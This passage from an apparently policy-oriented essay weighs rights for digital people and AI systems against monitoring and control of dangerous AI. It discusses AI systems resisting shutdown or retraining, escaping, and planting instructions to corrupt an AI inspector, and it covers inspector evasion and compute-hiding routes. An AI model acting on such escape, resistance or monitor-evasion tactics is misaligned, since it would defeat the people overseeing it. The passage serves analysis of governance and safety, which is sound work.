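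The delay could also be longer than the formula gives if the system limited what large computers did. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that restricting the growth of computing might slow the discovery of better algorithms, because many of the gains appear only at large scale. If inspectors only checked that nobody was abusing a digital person, developers could continue their experiments, and the methods they found would eventually help projects below the floor.

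To keep covering the same AI abilities, inspectors would have to extend the system to smaller and smaller machines. If the number of chips needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a monitoring threshold of 1,000 chips would have to drop to about 12 within four years, close to the limit of 16 that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored clusters. Legislators worried about AI would have a reason to lower the threshold that far, but those worried only about digital people would not, unless emulations could run on equally few chips.

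## Could protecting digital people weaken control of dangerous AI?

Protecting digital people could make AI more dangerous. Courts might treat inspecting a computer as searching a mind, and AI systems that their developers need to shut down might gain a right to keep running. A growing digital population would also need huge numbers of chips, which a dangerous project could use too.

### Searching a computer that holds a person

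In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, because a phone reveals so much about its owner's life. A computer that holds a digital person contains everything that person remembers, so courts would presumably protect it at least as well as a phone. If courts required evidence against a particular suspect before each search, inspectors could no longer check chips at random. Shavit's scheme relies on random checks to catch a large training run with a few hundred inspections.

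Digital people would also have good reason to demand confidential computing, since encryption would keep the server's owner from reading or editing their thoughts. An AI developer could rent the same encrypted space. Bostrom and Shulman concede that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. Attestation would help less than usual, because an emulator is a general program that runs any network of neurons loaded into it, and the network is the private part. A developer could load a network that wasn't copied from anyone's brain. A real digital person could also train an AI using the computing power meant for his own mind.

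Legislators could try to limit each person's private computing to the amount that person needs to live. If a mind needs 10^15 FLOP per second, which is the best guess, someone living at normal speed uses about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP a year. About 3,200 people would have to pool a year's allowance to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, and slow connections between their homes could prevent this. But if a mind needs 10^18 FLOP per second, just over three people's allowances would be enough. At 10^22, one person's allowance would reach the threshold in less than three hours. Minds that need this much computing would live in a few large data centres that are easy to find, but each person's home would have enough computing to hide a leading AI project.

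### The digital inspector

Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a private machine, report only whether a crime was under way, and then, unlike a human inspector, erase its memories of the visit. Its source code could be open, so that everyone concerned could check how it worked.

Limiting each report to a yes or a no would protect secrets very well. A corrupt inspector would need 128 days to smuggle out a 128-bit encryption key in its daily reports, because each report carries one bit. About half the reports would probably have to be alarms, which someone would notice. The greater worry is that the inspector's verdict might be wrong.

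Open code is reassuring if the inspector is a short list of rules that a programmer can read. But an inspector able to recognise a suffering mind or a hidden plan would have to be a capable AI itself, and most of its knowledge would be stored in trained weights that nobody can read that way. Bostrom and Shulman admit elsewhere in the *Propositions* that people would find it hard to verify that even a trustworthy AI was trustworthy. They suggest that most citizens might rely on chains of trust, each leading to an expert who had checked the AI.

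They also discuss "treaty bots", AIs that two parties who distrust each other might use to enforce an agreement. If the parties build one together, the more skilled side may plant a flaw that the other can't find. It is safer for the less skilled side to build the bot and the more skilled side to inspect it, provided the less skilled side can build one. For data centres, this suggests that a public agency should build the inspector and AI companies should examine it. Few governments could build one today without a company's help.

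The inspector also needs a list of crimes to look for. Human police miss most minor offences, but an inspector with full access might find every one, including any thoughts a dictator had banned. Publishing its code would let citizens see the list but not change it.

The list would also have to include dangerous AI, or the digital inspector would overlook it, as a human welfare inspector might. Training a powerful model is not a crime in most countries, so legislators would first have to create an offence, such as training above a threshold without a licence. They could also allow the inspector four reports instead of two: no crime, abuse of a mind, unlicensed training, or an AI running without authorization. Each report would then contain two bits of information instead of one, which would still reveal almost nothing about the occupants' lives.

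A dangerous AI might try to corrupt the inspector by leaving instructions for it among the files it had to read. Discarding the inspector's memories would help, because a fresh copy that knew nothing of the instructions would make the next visit. But every copy would have the same weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman warn that attackers could experiment on exact copies of a digital mind until they perfected an attack, then use it on all the others. Publishing the inspector would give attackers a copy to experiment on.

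Using inspectors from several independent makers would make any one trick less useful. The authorities could also plant violations and see whether the inspectors reported them. An inspector that overlooked one violation in five would have about a 99% chance of missing at least one of 20 planted cases. But an inspector with a secret loyalty could still pass every test. And once an inspector had discarded its memories, nobody could examine how it had reached its verdict, not even a person it had falsely accused. A sealed record that only a court could open would help, but it would reduce privacy somewhat.

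The difficulties here are in engineering and law. Digital people want to keep their thoughts private, but they gain nothing from a hidden training run on nearby computers, which might well produce an AI that attacks them. A trusted inspector would help both to protect digital people's privacy and to detect hidden training runs.

### When the dangerous AI may be a person

Safety engineers routinely confine, watch, deceive, alter and delete AI systems, all of which would be serious wrongs if done to people. In a 2025 paper, *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims judge the tension moderately strong and recommend looking first for measures that help with both safety and welfare, such as research into how AI systems work. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review by a philosophy research group, considers the discovery of this tension the sharpest conceptual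 contribution of the recent literature. *AI Welfare Risks* describes a partial tension, and argues that AI systems could be harmed by restrictions on their behaviour and by reinforcement learning, one of the main ways developers make them safe.

Bradley and Saad illustrate the conflict with the story of Emma, an emulation that a fictional company called OpenMind builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Before selling her labour, OpenMind has to make sure she is safe. It puts her in virtual situations where her values compete with humanity's interests. When she makes an undesirable choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It often lets her believe she has escaped, to see whether she will copy herself or exterminate her enemies. In one stage of testing, she experiences about ten million years in just under two calendar years. Testing groups of her copies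 takes another ten billion years of experience.

They list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma, several of which are ordinary safety measures. Surveillance is especially awkward because OpenMind needs to know how Emma behaves when she thinks nobody is watching. It therefore can't tell her about the surveillance, so she can't consent to it. If she approves later, that may only be because OpenMind has shaped her mind to approve.

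Athletes agree in advance to surprise drug tests. An emulation that starts out as a competent adult could perhaps agree that some of its experiences would be tests, without knowing which, and this seems a good answer. It doesn't work for Emma, because she would also have to agree to the process that makes her capable of agreeing to anything.

On this account, confining Emma wrongs her, even in pleasant conditions, because she has done nothing to deserve it. OpenMind might compare her confinement to quarantine, which also confines innocent people for the safety of others, but a quarantine normally lasts days or weeks, and the authorities don't infect the patient first. Bradley and Saad emphasise that OpenMind created the danger it is guarding against. They compare destroying Emma to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could be misused. OpenMind might also argue that a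 less careful rival would otherwise build such an AI first, but if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear.

The argument also applies to AI systems that aren't copies of people. Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that Emma has humanlike interests would mean her treatment needs to be justified, and they apply similar reasoning to the successors of today's language models. Making a system less humanlike makes it less likely to matter morally, but also makes it harder to know what would hurt it.

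If courts adopted such a low threshold and attached full rights to it, those rights would probably protect many of the most capable AI systems from deletion, retraining and confinement, which would be extremely dangerous. But Bradley and Saad do not propose releasing unaligned systems. They think there is strong moral reason to align any such system that somebody creates, and they conclude that developers should delay creating them. Following their argument would therefore improve safety. The danger arises mainly if developers build the systems anyway and legislators then protect them.

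Advocates for digital minds have their own reasons to want dangerous AI kept under control. According to a comment on the forum thread *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, Carl Shulman argued on a podcast that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AIs. An AI that seized power might not care about other digital minds, and it would control all the computers they ran on.

The digital inspector might have a complaint like Emma's if it were conscious and somebody erased its memories after every visit. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, no one should make it work without that consent. The ideal inspector would be capable enough for the job and clearly not a person, but nobody knows whether such an inspector is possible.

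### Rights that might make people safer

Some rights for AI systems could reduce the danger. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein make this case without assuming that AI systems are conscious. They argue that an AI company has strong reason to switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from the company's. The AI therefore has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to strike first.

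They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Here is an invented example, with the humans' payoff first in each pair:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose people now give the AI a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. If the AI gains w from this right and people lose the same amount, peace is worth 3 + w to the AI and 3 − w to people. Attacking a peaceful opponent is still worth 4 to either side. The AI is no longer tempted to attack if w is at least 1, but peace is then worth at most 2 to people, so they are more tempted to attack than before. Salib and Goldstein find that in many cases no set of protections like this can solve the problem. They add that people couldn't credibly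 promise to keep honouring the protections as AI became more capable.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. If trade is worth g to each side and is possible only in peace, mutual peace gives each side 3 + g. When g is more than 1, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. They mean ordinary bargains, such as trading computing power for a cure for a deadly cancer. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

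Even with trade, a side in this example that expects an attack does better by attacking, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Trade can therefore sustain peace but may not start it. Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may keep a comparative advantage for a long time, since an AI that was better at every task could still gain by leaving some tasks to people and spending its time on more valuable work. But that wouldn't give the AI a reason to keep the peace if it could gain more by taking people's land, electricity and chips.

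Paying AIs in computing power also has a danger. Better security would not restrain a misaligned AI that lawfully owned its chips. But property rights needn't prevent monitoring. A company that owns a chemical plant still has to admit safety inspectors, and legislators could require the same of an AI that owned chips.

Property would also give an AI something to lose. A misaligned AI that already expects its owner to switch it off has little to fear from further punishment, so Salib and Goldstein think that basic private rights have to come before enforceable legal duties. They identify many ways a catastrophic conflict could still arise even with these rights.

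A campaign for digital minds would probably begin by demanding protection from deletion and torture, because victims need that most urgently. If Salib and Goldstein are right, this protection alone would do little for human safety. Winning contract and property rights as well might do more, but those rights would be much harder to explain to voters who think the AI feels nothing.

### Restrict now, compensate later

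Bostrom and Shulman propose a compromise between freeing a dangerous AI and destroying it. Society would restrict the AI for now, keep a copy and compensate it later, once sophisticated AI law enforcement had made the restrictions unnecessary. They think misaligned AIs may be owed compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety.

Ideally, a developer would permanently save the full state of each running copy when shutting it down. If that was too expensive, it could save the trained model and everything needed to reconstruct the final state, including the random numbers and users' keystrokes. Tiny hardware errors might prevent an exact reconstruction, as they do when inspectors repeat part of a training run. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a storage budget of around 0.1% of what the AI costs to run may be reasonable. For a system that costs $100 million to run, that would be $100,000.

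A saved AI that isn't running needs no processor time and presumably feels nothing, so ordering it to stop would no longer mean killing it. Officials could pause an AI in an emergency and justify it to a judge afterwards, as police do when they arrest someone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran code on its servers for about four days, which would have left little time for a contested hearing before pausing them.

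Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the moral problem. Nobody has a clear rule for when to make a backup or a plan for preserving it indefinitely, and restoring several versions of a mind may wrongfully create more of them. They are also sceptical of compensation. Paying a prisoner for forced labour doesn't make the labour fair, and a generous gift to one copy of Emma can't make up for what OpenMind did to another. Saving every copy would at least let the compensation go to the one that suffered.

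Preservation also conflicts with security, because the safest way to handle a dangerous file is to keep few copies or none. If thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing a stored AI, they have about a 40% chance of getting it within 50 years. Its keepers could reduce the risk by storing it offline, encrypting it and dividing the key among several institutions, so that none could run it alone.

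Promising compensation could give an AI a reason to cooperate. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of escaping if it tries, values escape at 100 and values the promised compensation at 50. If it would lose the compensation by trying to escape, it does better to cooperate if it thinks people are more than 20% likely to keep their word. However, the argument from fairness supports compensating every restricted AI, including those that resisted, and that would remove the incentive. An AI might also doubt the promise because, as Salib and Goldstein argue, nothing binds people to keep it.

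### More people, more chips

A hundred million digital people would need about 50 million H100s, based on the best guess for the brain's computing speed. Those chips would take about 61 sites the size of New Carlisle, which together could draw about 63 gigawatts. If a mind needs a thousand times as much computing, a population that large is out of reach for the foreseeable future, and the problem hardly arises.

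Factories that supplied all these chips would probably make chips cheaper for everyone, including dangerous AI projects, and an escaped AI would have more chips to seize. A monitor with a 5% margin of error could overlook the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, while the same margin at New Carlisle alone could hide the equivalent of 41,000.

Random checks would work better. Suppose a forbidden training run uses 100,000 chips for a month. If the world had four million chips, inspectors using Shavit's scheme would have to check 96 of them for a 90% chance of catching the run. If it had 54 million, they would have to check about 1,300. Checking that many every month would take about 16 inspectors at his rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, if the law let them inspect chips with people living on them.

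Digital people would also hinder a dangerous AI project by competing with it for chips, which would raise prices until chip production caught up with demand. To take over 100,000 occupied chips, a developer would have to evict about 200,000 digital people, and some of them would surely complain.

The speed of growth may be harder to manage than the size of the population. If the population doubled every year and the number of inspectors grew by 10% a year, each inspector would be responsible for about 20 times as many people after five years. Bostrom and Shulman want rules on the reproduction of digital minds for other reasons, such as preventing companies and states from creating minds whose lives wouldn't be good enough. The same rules could keep the population from growing too fast for inspectors to keep up.

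If only one country restricted the copying of digital people, it might fall behind countries that didn't. Bostrom and Shulman expect fast-growing digital populations to make unclaimed resources, especially in space, much more important, and think a society with access to those resources could quickly dwarf the others. They recommend supplementing the Outer Space Treaty, partly to discourage unsafe AI development in pursuit of them. An international agreement on population growth would be difficult to negotiate, but digital people don't need unlimited copying to be safe. Slower growth would make it easier to protect those who already existed.

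### What institutions could not settle

Better institutions could largely reconcile privacy with inspection and growth with monitoring. But when one system is both dangerous and a person, they can't fully reconcile treating it as a free person with protecting others from it. No court or agency can find out how an AI behaves when it believes it is free without deceiving it about where it is, or confine an AI that has done no harm without confining someone innocent. Consent in advance, short pauses and later compensation reduce the wrong, and a society facing a real threat might reasonably accept the rest.

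Developers could avoid much of the conflict by building fewer systems of this kind. Bradley and Saad suggest exploring a ban on designs that combine signs of consciousness with dangerous abilities. They also suggest exploring a tax, calculated by multiplying the strength of a system's claim to moral status by how badly its owner would be treating it if the claim were correct. An owner would pay nothing if either number was zero. To set the tax, though, officials would have to know what was happening inside the computer, which would again require monitoring.

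A ban on systems that are both conscious and dangerous would be hard to reconcile with digital people. An emulation shows nearly every sign of consciousness that a human being does, and a team of emulations running at a thousand times human speed could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Enforcing the ban would mean limiting their speed, their number or their access to weapons and laboratories, which some of them would see as discrimination. Ordinary AI should be easier to deal with, because most customers don't need the AI that does their work to be conscious. But nobody yet knows whether developers can build highly capable AI without making it conscious.
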